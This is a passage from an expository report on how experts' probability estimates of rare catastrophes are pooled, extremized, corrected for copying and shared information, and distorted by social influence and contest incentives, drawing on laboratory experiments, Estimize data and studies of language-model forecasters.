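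The starting point affects the result of the odds-multiplying rule more than anything else. The original ten reports give 99.7% from a starting point of 1%, 37% from 2% and 0.01% from 5%. Experts on catastrophic risk could easily disagree about whether to start at 1% or 5%, so the rule is little use to a panel like this one unless its members first agree on a starting point and then gather separate evidence.

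Pooling causes a different problem when experts report in sequence. If they all reason correctly, the last report already reflects all the evidence. In the earlier example, five such experts ended at the correct 0.19%, but the mean of their reports is 1.15% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.75%. The last report alone is therefore more accurate than either pooled estimate.

### How many independent estimates a panel is worth

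Most panels lie somewhere between complete copying and complete independence. A standard formula expresses this as an effective number of independent estimates. Suppose that *n* estimates all have the same error variance, σ², and that each pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their average is then σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives:

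*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Twenty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.9 independent experts.

| Correlation between errors | 5 experts | 20 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel. At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the panel from 20 to 40 raises the effective number by less than 0.05. Adding one equally accurate expert with independent errors to the panel of 20 could raise it from 1.9 to 2.9, but only if the organiser gives that expert about a third of the total weight. A plain average of the 21 estimates would give the new expert a weight of only 1/21, and the effective number would be about 2.1.

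The effective number also indicates how far to extremize. If experts' evidence is equally strong and its errors are normally distributed with the same correlation ρ between each pair, the correct extremizing factor is *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. For three reports of 10%, a starting point of 1% and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.5 and the pooled probability is 27%. The model of Satopää and colleagues multiplies the same expression by a second term and replaces the correlation with the share of each forecaster's information that overlaps with another's.

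The formula requires a value for ρ, which nobody can measure directly for catastrophic risk because the true risk, and therefore each expert's error, is unknown. The spread of the estimates is a poor substitute because experts can agree through copying or through independent evidence.

### Why the mean overweights what everyone knows

A mean can give too much weight to shared information even if nobody copies anybody. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, proved this for analysts predicting company earnings. Suppose ten analysts read the same public report, and each also has one equally reliable piece of private evidence. Each analyst sensibly gives half the weight to the report and half to the private evidence. In the average of their forecasts, the report still has half the weight, and each piece of private evidence has a twentieth.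 But there are 11 equally reliable sources, so each should have a weight of 1/11, and the report has more than five times that. Adding analysts makes the imbalance worse, because the report keeps half the weight while the share it should have shrinks.

Kim and colleagues correct the mean by adding a positive multiple of its latest change. In the example, this would work if the analysts had first made forecasts from the public report alone. The change in the mean would then reflect only their private evidence, which the mean underweights, and moving the mean a further 9/11 of that change would give all 11 pieces of information equal weight. But copying would undermine the correction. If the mean had changed because nine analysts moved towards a prominent colleague, the correction would exaggerate that colleague's influence.

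Averaging probabilities has the same problem. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) points out that an average of two experts' probabilities counts their shared prior information twice, which pulls the average too close to the probability they started from. This supports extremizing, but the paper also finds cases where the pooled forecast should be less extreme than the average.

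### When extremizing helps and when it harms

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why average forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. One reason is that probabilities stop at 0 and 100%. If the evidence supports 1%, an expert who errs upwards might say 20%, but one who errs downwards can't go below zero. Errors therefore pull the mean towards 50%. The median avoids this problem, as does the geometric mean of odds, at least roughly.

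The second reason applies to all three averages. Forecasters who know they are missing information sensibly give less extreme probabilities. Someone whose evidence points strongly towards an event may say 60% because the evidence they haven't seen could point the other way. If many forecasters say 60% based on different evidence, a person who could see all of it should be much more confident than any of them.

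Baron and colleagues tested this on 80 questions about international events, using forecasts from a study with nearly 2,000 participants. The best extremizing factors were 2.43 for the mean and 1.78 for the median among people who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question, and 3.08 and 2.34 among the less expert. This fits the explanation, since people who know more have less reason to hold back, and the median needs correcting for only one of the two problems. Extremizing the experts' mean cut its average squared error from 0.187 to 0.148. These factors were chosen in hindsight, so the improvement on new questions might be smaller. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) found that a formula with one adjustable parameter outperformed several common pooling rules on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts of 69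 geopolitical events.

The benefit of extremizing depends on forecasters holding different evidence. Extremizing the 10% from Ada, Ben and Carla to 55% improves the group's estimate if each found separate evidence, but makes it far too high if Ben and Carla copied Ada. Extremizing also magnifies the effect of partial copying. Adding five copies of 10% to the ten estimates raises the geometric mean of odds from 2.8% to 4.3%. After extremizing by a factor of 2 from a base rate of 1%, the same copies raise the result from 7.5% to 16.6%.

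Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. They suggest this is because the members are well informed and work together, so each member's forecast already includes most of what the team knows. They recommend averaging the predictions of close collaborators and extremizing more when forecasters study separate sources.

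They also prove that extremizing a certain kind of average is more likely to help than to harm, however the information is distributed, as long as forecasters don't all have equal amounts of it. But their model assumes that forecasters are well calibrated, and people who neglect redundancy are not. In the earlier example of five such experts, the evidence supported 0.19%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives about 4%, and extremizing that by a factor of 2 from the 1% starting point raises it to 15%. No positive factor could produce 0.19%, because the pooled estimate is above the starting point and 0.19% is below it.

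For rare events, even the direction of the adjustment is disputable. Baron and colleagues extremize away from 50%, which is natural for questions such as whether a government will fall. Extremizing the ten experts' 2.8% this way by a factor of 2 gives 0.08%. Extremizing by the same factor from a base rate of 1% gives 7.5%, about 90 times as much. The second method seems better suited to catastrophic risk, where someone with no special knowledge would hardly start at 50%, but it requires agreement on the base rate.

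Election forecasters can choose the extremizing factor that worked best on past questions. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives the freedom to choose this factor as a reason for scepticism about extremizing. The concern is greater for catastrophes, because there are no outcomes to show that someone chose a bad factor.

Satopää and colleagues estimate the factor without using outcomes. They infer that forecasters whose answers are far from 50% are well informed, and that forecasters with similar answers have overlapping information. On 44 superforecasters' early predictions of 123 events, their method had an average squared error of 0.123, compared with 0.132 for the mean and 0.128 for the geometric mean of odds. Neither inference works well for catastrophic risk. A person who says 0.1% may know a great deal, or may know only that catastrophes are rare.

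### Asking experts to predict each other's answers

A reader who can't tell what information experts share could ask them. Two methods do this indirectly by having each person give an answer and predict the others' answers.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single question crowd wisdom problem*, argue that voting favours shallow, widely shared information over specialist knowledge. They propose choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted would.

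Suppose an organiser asks a large panel whether a hazard is serious or minor, and both answers start out equally likely. Everyone knows that 40% of experts will find alarming evidence if the hazard is serious, but only 20% will if it is minor. Those who find such evidence put a 67% probability on "serious" and vote for it. The rest put it at 43% and vote for "minor". The majority therefore votes "minor" whether or not the hazard is serious, so the majority result is useless for telling which is true.

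The method finds the right answer by comparing the votes with the experts' predictions of them. Experts with alarming evidence expect about 33% of the panel to vote "serious", and the others expect about 29%. The actual share is 40% if the hazard is serious, which is above both predictions, and 20% if it is minor, which is below both. The surprisingly popular answer is therefore right in both cases, even though only a minority gives it when the hazard is serious.

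Pivoting applies a similar idea to numerical estimates. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask people for their own best estimate and for the average they expect others to give. The second answer helps to reveal what the group has in common. In the simplest version, called minimal pivoting, the organiser takes the average estimate and moves it away from the average prediction by the distance between them:

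pivoted estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction)

In a hypothetical example, a panel estimates the share of laboratories that had an accident last year, and the true figure is 40%. All the experts have read a report that says 20%. Each also has private evidence, which is as reliable as the report and averages 40% across the panel. They give the two sources equal weight, so their average estimate is 30%. Each expects the others to have read the same report and to have private evidence in line with the expert's own estimate. Their average prediction of the others' estimates is therefore halfway between 20% and 30%, or 25%. Minimal pivoting moves the group's estimate from 30% to 35%, which halves the error.

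Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* reports three experiments, two of them in real-world settings, which suggest that minimal pivoting can do significantly better than a plain average. Rilling's *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a stronger correction for the same bias. In the laboratory example, moving the estimate twice as far would give exactly 40%, but the right distance depends on how much of the experts' information is shared.

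Both methods can produce an answer before the outcome is known, so an organiser could use them on questions about catastrophe, but it is harder to say whether the answers would be any good. The surprisingly popular method works in the example because experts' evidence depends on which answer is true, and the experts know roughly how it does. It is much less clear how today's expert opinion would differ between a world where a catastrophe happens in 2090 and one where it doesn't. The method would be better suited to a question about present conditions, such as whether a particular safeguard works.

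Published estimates are a more immediate problem. If the laboratory panel had already seen its own average of 30%, everyone would predict 30%. There would be no gap between estimate and prediction, so pivoting would leave the figure at 30% even though the shared report still had too much influence. In the vote on the hazard, a recent survey showing that 40% of experts considered it serious would have the same effect, because a vote of 40% would no longer surprise anyone. Both methods need experts who can make an informed guess about their colleagues' views without having seen them, but people who study existential risk have often seen them.

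Pivoting is also less suited to low probabilities. In an experiment where people estimated a coin's chance of landing heads, Palley and Soll found that minimal pivoting helped most when the true chance was near 50% and less when it was near 0 or 100%. The formula can even produce a negative probability. If experts' own estimates of a risk average 3% and they expect their colleagues to average 8%, the pivoted estimate is −2%. Applying the same adjustment to log odds would give 1.1%.

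An organiser could test the methods by using the same panel on questions that resolve soon. Success would be encouraging but not decisive, because the experts' shared information might differ between near and distant events. Reciprocal scoring also asks forecasters to predict others' answers, but it uses the predictions to reward effort, not to remove shared information from the pool.

### Giving copies less weight

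An organiser who knows who copied whom can easily correct for it. Easwaran and colleagues give an example with three people who hold separate evidence. One puts the probability of a claim at 80%, and the other two put it at 60%. Those two combine their evidence by multiplying their odds, and both move to 69%. If the first person then pools the two 69% reports as if they were independent, the result is 95%, because this counts the other two people's evidence twice. Halving the weight of each 69% report, by taking the square root of its odds, gives the correct 90%.

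The same approach works for five people whose views are only partly dependent. If their views together carry as much information as those of three independent people, each can have a weight of 3/5. Easwaran and colleagues don't offer a general method for setting these weights, and leave open whether a simple formula exists. Organisers can also weight experts by their accuracy on test questions, but this doesn't show who copied whom, and two accurate experts may rely on the same source.

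In the panel of 15, the weights are easy to find. Seven people say 10%, but only two of them reached it independently, so each of the seven should have a weight of 2/7. With these weights, the mean returns to 8.5%, the geometric mean of odds to 2.8% and the weighted median to 3.5%, the same values as without the copies.

But it has not recovered anything the five newcomers knew. Suppose that, instead of having no evidence, each of them had done separate research that pointed to 0.5%, but reported 10% out of deference to better-known colleagues. If they had reported 0.5%, the mean of the 15 estimates would have been 5.8%, the median 1% and the geometric mean of odds 1.6%. The organiser still receives five reports of 10%, as before, and weighting can at best discard them. Only the newcomers can supply their 0.5% estimates, and they are most likely to do so if the organiser asks before showing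 them anyone else's number.

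## Laboratory experiments on seeing other people's estimates

Whether real experts would repeat 10%, as the five newcomers did, depends on how people weigh others' answers against their own evidence. Experimenters can study this by giving each participant a known piece of evidence and paying for accuracy. They can then compare each person's answer with the best answer given what that person knew, and with the best answer the group could have reached by sharing all its evidence.

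### Guessing which urn

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, turned the two-choice model into a game for groups of six students. The experimenter secretly chose one of two equally likely urns. Urn A held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and urn B held one "a" and two "b"s. Each student privately saw one ball from the chosen urn, heard all the earlier guesses, and then announced their own guess about which urn it was. The ball's label matched the correct urn with probability 2/3.

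In 56 rounds, the early guesses favoured one urn strongly enough that a student whose ball suggested the other urn did best to copy them. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds, sometimes on the wrong urn. Hung and Plott (2001) replicated the experiment and added a version that rewarded conformity, modelled on proceedings where people have an incentive to match everyone else's reports. They also observed substantial cascades.

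Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments and concluded that people copy others less often than they should. The average participant went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker calculated that when following others was the best choice, participants earned 53% of the possible payoff, barely more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

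Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment with the same title, found the same reluctance to follow others but a much smaller loss from it. Weizsäcker had worked out the best choice in each situation from how often each urn turned out to be right in the data. Those frequencies partly reflected luck in the draws, which participants could not foresee. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues instead used the true odds, which participants knew. To show that this matters, they simulated players who understood the odds and made only occasional mistakes. By the corrected measure, the simulated players followed others 88% of the time when they should have, compared with only 61% by Weizsäcker's measure.

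With the correction, and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions, real participants followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis. They followed their own signal in 92% of the cases where that was best. The typical participant switched to following others once the odds against their own signal reached about 1.6 to 1. Participants earned 87% of the best possible payoff when they should have followed others and 93% when they should have followed their own signal.

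*They don't Know Better than I do*, a study of advice-taking, also notes that people tend to favour their initial judgements. Its experiment tested whether they would rely on a crowd that was always better than they were. As in the cascade models, this stubbornness can help the people who answer later. However, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, cite a 2015 study by March and Ziegelmeyer in which even participants with very precise private information tended to lose out when enough less-informed people contradicted them.

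### Adding up earlier answers

Double counting is difficult to detect in urn experiments, because copying a unanimous group is usually the right choice anyway. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker therefore designed a task that needs only addition and subtraction. Their 168 participants, students at University College London, played in groups of 12. Each privately received a signal, the number of heads minus the number of tails in 100 simulated coin flips, and then tried to work out the sum of that signal and all the signals from earlier turns. They could see the earlier answers but not the signals behind them, so the task has the same structure as the redundancy-neglect model. An exact answer earned £24, with 25p deducted for each unit of error.

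In the single-file treatment, participants answered one at a time. If everybody reasons correctly, the previous answer equals the sum of all earlier signals, so the next person only has to add their own. About 75% of answers followed this rule. In most of the other cases, participants counted earlier signals more than once, though some ignored their predecessors altogether.

Any mistake stayed in the sequence because later participants who applied the rule built on it. After the third turn, only 17% of answers were exactly right. In one game, several participants added up all the previous answers, and the answers rose above 1,800 before others brought them back towards zero.

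In the harder treatment, four participants answered simultaneously in each of six periods, and everyone saw all the answers from earlier periods. People in the second period should add their own signal to the sum of the four first-period answers, so each second-period answer contains all four first-period signals. Someone in the third period who adds up the second-period answers counts every first-period signal four times. The correct third-period answer is the sum of the second-period answers, minus three times the sum of the first-period answers, plus one's own signal.

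Participants did this correctly in about 35% of third-period answers, even though the step is unintuitive. In the last three periods, the correct calculations are more complicated, and participants followed them in only about 10% of answers. By the final period, the average answer was more than 600 away from zero, while the true totals were mostly between 10 and 70 away. A one-point increase in the first-period signals raised final answers by nearly 20 points, when it should have raised them by one.

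| | One person at a time | Four people at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings | £18.25 | £14.93 |
| Earnings from reporting only one's own signals | £16.99 | £18.32 |
| Share of wrong answers that erred in the direction of double counting | 72% | 78% |
| How much people should have shrunk what they inferred from others | 31% | 98% |

Participants in the harder treatment would have earned more if they had not seen anyone else's answers. Seeing others' answers appeared to help in the single-file treatment, but the benefit might disappear in a longer sequence. Eyster and colleagues simulated 48 turns with a similar mix of behaviour, in which 81% of people used the correct rule. The last person earned £8.26 on average, compared with £11.87 for someone who ignored the others.

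Understanding the problem may not help a participant if the others don't. In one game with four people at a time, a participant whose target was −2 applied the formula that would have been right if everyone else had reasoned correctly, and got −2,046, the worst answer in the game. An expert who tries to correct published estimates for overlap has the same difficulty, because the right correction depends on both who read whom and whether those people had already corrected for it.

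This result does not hold in every task. In *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2017) asked people, one after another, to state their beliefs about the value of a good. Each person first saw a private signal and the earlier statements. A model in which people overrate their own evidence fitted the answers better than one in which they double count other people's. This is closer to the reluctance found in the urn experiments. How often people neglect redundancy seems to depend heavily on how many overlapping reports they have to untangle.

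### When the overlap is known

When people answer in sequence, a participant who double counts might be confused about the evidence or wrong about how other people reason. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, removed the second possibility by using computers as sources. Participants in Bonn estimated the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an equally reliable signal. One group saw all four signals, while the other saw A's signal and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. They knew exactly how the averages were calculated and had to pass a test on this before starting.

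In one task, the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where each of the last three numbers was the average of A's signal, 12, and one other signal. They could recover the original signals by undoing the averages, but someone who took the four numbers at face value would give A's signal far too much weight and answer 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The two groups' answers differed in the predicted direction in nine of the ten tasks. Participants in the main experiment lost nearly half their average performance-related earnings.

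Enke and Zimmermann measured the error on a scale where 0 means a full correction for overlap and 1 means none. The median participant scored 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 without them. Most people scored near 0 or 1, so the group average describes few of them. Tripling the payment made people spend longer on the problem but hardly changed the median, which was 0.65, so laziness seems an unlikely explanation.

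The number of reports mattered more. With only two computers and one average, the median score fell to zero. When the researchers kept two computers but sent the average through three intermediaries, the median score rose to 0.25, although the arithmetic was no harder. In another version, each participant worked through both overlapping and separate reports, which drew their attention to the difference, and the vast majority then answered correctly. These results suggest that readers of catastrophic risk estimates can correct for overlap if it is small and somebody points it out, but the task is much harder with 20 estimates and an unknown number of shared sources.

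People may know in general that separate sources are better and still fail to apply this to a particular case. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) report four experiments in which people were as confident in a conclusion when all the agreement came from a single primary source as when it came from independent ones. Participants made this mistake even right after saying that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

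### Better individuals and no better a crowd

Most experts see a few numbers and revise their own, without trying to combine them. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) studied this kind of revision in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students factual questions, such as the population of Switzerland and the number of murders there. The students answered each question five times. Between answers, some saw the group's average, some saw every individual estimate and some saw neither.

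Lorenz and colleagues found that seeing other people's estimates made participants' answers more alike but did not make the group's average more accurate. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers, so the range gave outsiders a worse idea of where it lay. Participants also became more confident as their answers converged.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that the participants themselves had gained. Both claims can be true. For any set of estimates:

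average squared error of individuals = squared error of their mean + variance of their estimates

Suppose 30 laboratories had an accident last year, and Ada, Ben and Carla estimate the number at 10, 20 and 30. They see the mean, 20, and each moves their estimate halfway towards it.

| | Estimates | Mean | Individuals' average squared error | Squared error of the mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
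| Before | 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 167 | 100 | 67 |
| After | 15, 20, 25 | 20 | 117 | 100 | 17 |

The individuals' average squared error falls by 50, entirely because the variance of their estimates falls by 50. The mean is still 20, which is wrong by ten. The truth was at the edge of the original range and is now outside it. Even the individuals' gain depends on the scoring method. If an organiser penalises the size of the error instead of its square, the average penalty is ten both before and after, because Ada's improvement equals Carla's loss.

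Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), replying to Farrell, warned of "a collective tunnel vision". Which side of the dispute matters more depends on who will use the estimates. An expert deciding alone will usually do better after seeing colleagues' answers. A reader who pools a whole panel's estimates gains nothing from that improvement, because pooling would have cancelled the experts' separate errors anyway. That reader also loses the warning that a wide spread of estimates would have given.

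Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that groups improved in accuracy by similar amounts whether their members saw all the shared estimates or only the average. Reported confidence might also affect how a group's opinions change. Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, showed 59 people another person's answer and confidence for 15 factual questions. They used the participants' revisions to build a model in which repeated exchanges could lead a group to converge or split.

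### Who sees whom

The mean stayed at 20 in the laboratory example only because all three people moved by the same proportion towards the same number. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, tested what happens when connections differ. They placed online participants in networks, where each person answered a question and then revised it after seeing the average of their contacts' estimates. In some networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in others one person was connected to everybody and the rest saw only that person's answer.

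The average became more accurate in the equal networks because people whose first answers were good tended to revise them less, which moved the average towards their answers. In the example, if Carla, who was right, keeps her estimate of 30 while Ada and Ben move halfway to the mean, the new mean is 21.7. If Ada keeps her estimate instead and the other two move, it falls to 18.3. In the centralised networks, the average moved towards the central person's answer, whether or not that made it more accurate. If Ada were at the centre and the other two moved halfway towards her 10, the mean would fall from 20 to 15. With Carla at the centre, it would rise to 25.

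*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this pattern deliberately. It reports that answers cluster more tightly around a biased value after social influence, and recommends taking into account how individuals respond to influence instead of counting everyone equally. This would be risky for questions about catastrophe, because an expert may have good private evidence for refusing to change an estimate, but may also be overconfident or have a public reputation that depends on the original number.

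Whether social influence improves estimates depends on more than the structure of the network. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. They found that the effect of a centralised network depends on how much people's estimates vary before they see anyone else's.

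The earlier panel of ten experts shows one way this can happen. Their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 50%, and the one very high answer pulled the mean up to 8.5%. Suppose the true figure is 2%. If everyone moves halfway towards one prominent member's estimate, the mean gets closer to the truth for seven of the ten possible choices of that member. But if the prominent member said 50%, the mean rises to 29%. One person's influence therefore often makes a lopsided panel's mean more accurate, with a small chance of making it much less accurate.

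Discussion can also help more than exchanging numbers alone. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (2026) describes earlier work on discussion that found herding in some studies and improvement in others. It cites one success, since replicated in several settings, in which averaging the consensus answers of small groups was significantly more accurate than averaging the answers of a large independent crowd. Members of each group can correct one another's mistakes, and the groups' answers stay partly independent because the groups don't talk to each other.

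### Language models as forecasters

Researchers have run a similar experiment on AI systems, using forecasts of real events. Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, compared 12 language models with 925 human forecasters on 31 yes-or-no questions. The models' pooled forecast was about as accurate as the humans'. In a second study, the researchers showed the median human forecast to two of the models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and asked them to revise their own forecasts. The models' accuracy improved by between 17% and 28%, but averaging the human and machine forecasts gave more accurate results.

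Newer models have replaced both systems, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The comparison is still useful for designing a panel. An organiser who keeps the human and model forecasts separate can choose how to weight them. If the model's input includes the human median, its forecast will depend on that median to an unknown degree, and pooling the two will count part of the median twice.

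Models can also make the same mistakes without seeing one another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were not forecasts, and the rate of agreement on wrong answers is not the correlation used in the effective-number formula. But if forecasting errors had a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 12 models would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent forecasters. Shared errors of this kind may be one reason Kauk found close agreement among newer models.

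Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, found that AI models answering reasoning questions often went along with a wrong majority when shown answers from other simulated participants. A panel of AI forecasters therefore needs a blind round as much as a human panel does, but a blind round cannot remove errors that come from similar training.

### How far the results apply to catastrophe

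Like these participants, experts on catastrophic risk see numbers without the evidence behind them, answer partly in sequence, and may see several numbers that come from the same source. But Enke and Zimmermann told their participants exactly how the reports overlapped, while experts reading published estimates usually have to guess. Eyster and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could be misleading in either direction. People might handle real opinions more sensibly than sums of coin flips, or the simple task might have made the problem of overlap unusually easy to notice.

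Unlike questions about extinction by 2100, every experimental question had a known answer, so researchers could tell harmful agreement from useful learning. This difference may matter less for the experts themselves, because even quick feedback does not reliably teach people to stop double counting. In Enke and Zimmermann's first example, the true number was 10, so the people who overweighted A's signal happened to be closer to it than those who reasoned correctly. Participants in a related market experiment learned the true answer after every round and still improved little.

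When experts estimate small risks, the organiser's choice of which summary to show them can change the result as much as new evidence would, a difficulty that the laboratory tasks mostly avoid. Suppose three experts put a risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, see that their mean is 3.7%, and each move halfway towards it. Their new estimates are 1.9%, 2.4% and 6.9%. The mean is still 3.7%, but the median has more than doubled from 1%, and the geometric mean of odds has tripled from about 1.0% to 3.1%. If the experts had instead seen the median and moved halfway towards it, the mean would have fallen to about 2.4%.

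The participants were also mostly students or members of the public, whose professional reputations did not depend on their answers. They usually exchanged numbers without arguments. Experts might be less swayed by a poor estimate because they know the subject, or more swayed because they know and respect the person who gave it. An experiment on Estimize, a website for forecasts of company earnings, was closer to expert practice because it tested the effect of hiding earlier estimates from people forecasting real events.

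## Records of forecasters whose predictions can be checked

Public companies announce their earnings every three months, so people who forecast earnings soon learn how far off they were. Estimize, founded in 2011, collects such forecasts from anyone who registers. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied 2,516 of its users. A third were financial professionals, and most of the others were students or people working in other industries.

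### What happened when Estimize hid the crowd

Before forecasting, a user could open a page with the company's past earnings, the average Wall Street forecast, and every Estimize forecast so far along with their average. Da and Huang had logs of who opened it. Users who looked at the page for more than five seconds made forecasts about 0.7 cents per share more accurate. But Da and Huang estimate that if everyone looked, the group's average would be 3.8 cents less accurate than if nobody did, which is a large difference given that the median error was three cents.

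These figures could mislead, because users may have looked at others' forecasts only when they knew little themselves. In 2015, Da and Huang therefore ran an experiment with the site. They hid the Estimize forecasts for randomly chosen companies from randomly chosen users, but left the Wall Street average visible. They then paired each blind forecast with the closest one in the sequence from a user who could see everything. This gave them 103 earnings announcements with at least 15 pairs each.

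The users who could see the crowd were again more accurate individually, by about a quarter of a cent. But the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the actual earnings in 62 of the 103 cases. If the two methods were equally good, the blind average would win that often about 2% of the time. (Da and Huang report a probability below 0.01%, which does not fit these counts under a standard binomial test.)

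In a pilot with 13 companies, users who could not see other forecasts gave their own, then saw the full page and could revise. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. The ten gains were so small that the two losses, mainly one of three cents on the drug company Gilead, cancelled them. Across all 13 companies, the two averages had the same mean absolute error to within a hundredth of a cent. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence that hiding forecasts usually improves accuracy than that the improvement is large.

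Estimize found the results so convincing that since November 2015 it has required users to give their own forecast before seeing anyone else's. Before the experiment, the site's average beat the Wall Street average 56.7% of the time. In the year after the change, it did so 64.1% of the time for the same companies. The improvement was largest for announcements with ten or fewer forecasts, and for those with more than 30 it was small enough to be due to chance. This was a before-and-after comparison rather than an experiment, so other changes at Estimize or on Wall Street could have contributed.

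Forecasters can each become more accurate by looking at one another's forecasts while their average becomes less accurate. Suppose ten people forecast in turn, with independent errors of similar size, and each gives equal weight to their own evidence and to the average of the forecasts so far. The tenth person's expected squared error falls by 70%. But the first person's evidence gets 35% of the weight in the final average and the tenth person's only 5%, when each should get 10%. The final average has an expected squared error 75% higher than if nobody had seen the earlier forecasts, which makes it less accurate than the average of six independent forecasts.

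From the third person onwards, each person in this example would be more accurate if they copied even more. Estimize users also gave their own information more weight than was best for their own accuracy, even after viewing the page, although viewing it reduced the excess by about two-thirds. A group can therefore lose information through copying even if its members copy less than would be best for their own accuracy.

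Users relied more on the crowd when the page included forecasts from influential users, whom Da and Huang identified partly by how often other people viewed them. Influence was associated with making many forecasts and attracting many views, but not with accuracy. When influential users forecast above the consensus on a day when the company's share price fell, the final average tended to become less accurate. Their forecasts below the consensus on days when the price rose had no clear effect.

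### Reputations and prizes

Forecasters don't always report what they believe. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) modelled people who want to appear competent. If capable people tend to see the same evidence while incapable people guess, an unusual answer looks like a guess. Someone who is wrong along with everyone else can also blame bad luck. People who want to appear competent may therefore stay near the consensus even when they have good reasons to leave it.

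This incentive should be weaker for people whose reputations are secure. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, had long experience or worked for a large brokerage. That fits the reputational explanation, but these analysts may also have had better information, which would justify bolder forecasts.

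Contests give forecasters an incentive to differ from one another instead of herding. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) and Lichtendahl and co-authors (2013) studied forecasters who want to beat their rivals. A forecaster who reports the same number as everyone else cannot beat them, so contestants may exaggerate whatever is distinctive in their own evidence.

Forecasting tournaments usually use a proper scoring rule, such as the squared-error penalty, which rewards people for reporting what they believe. David Manheim, who asked infectious-disease experts about a disease that kills a billion people, has pointed out that these rules no longer reward honesty if only the top rank counts. Suppose all the contestants believe an event is 90% likely, and all but one report 90%. If the remaining contestant reports 95%, their expected penalty rises only from 0.09 to 0.0925, but they have a 90% chance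 of beating everyone else.

A contest with a single prize can push forecasts of rare events up or down. If everyone believes a risk is 1% and reports 1%, a contestant who reports 0.5% has a 99% chance of winning. But if 200 contestants all report zero, each has only about a 0.5% chance. A contestant who switches back to 1% will win alone if the event happens, which doubles their chance to about 1%. An organiser who sees only the reports can't easily tell how much of the spread comes from such strategy.

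Prizes can reduce the incentive to stand out by rewarding more than first place. Metaculus divides a tournament's prize pool among participants according to how accurate they were and how much they forecast. Estimize awards points on a scale that rises steeply for beating Wall Street, but it also penalizes bold errors steeply and keeps the exact formula secret. In an experiment on Estimize, forecasts from users who could see the crowd's estimates were about 11% less spread out than forecasts from users who could not, so copying seems to have outweighed any urge to stand out. For some announcements with fewer than 15 contributors, however, forecasts could be more spread out when people saw each other's numbers. Da and Huang suggest that strategy may matter more among a few competitors.

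Exaggeration can also improve a pooled estimate. In the earlier example, ten analysts each sensibly gave half the weight to a report they had all read, so the report had too much influence on their average. If a contest led each analyst to give 10/11 of the weight to private evidence, the average would correctly weight all 11 sources equally. But a reader who followed only one analyst would be worse off, because each forecast would give the shared report too little weight.

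### Tests on analysts and economists

Similar forecasts might reflect copying or shared information. In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) used companies' actual earnings to look for deliberate herding without knowing what each analyst knew.

Suppose the consensus forecast of a company's earnings is $1.00 per share, and an analyst privately thinks earnings are equally likely to be above or below $1.10. If the analyst reports $1.10, the forecast will turn out too high half the time. It will be too high less often if the analyst moves towards the consensus and reports $1.05, and more often if the analyst exaggerates and reports $1.15. The pattern is reversed when the analyst's private estimate is below the consensus.

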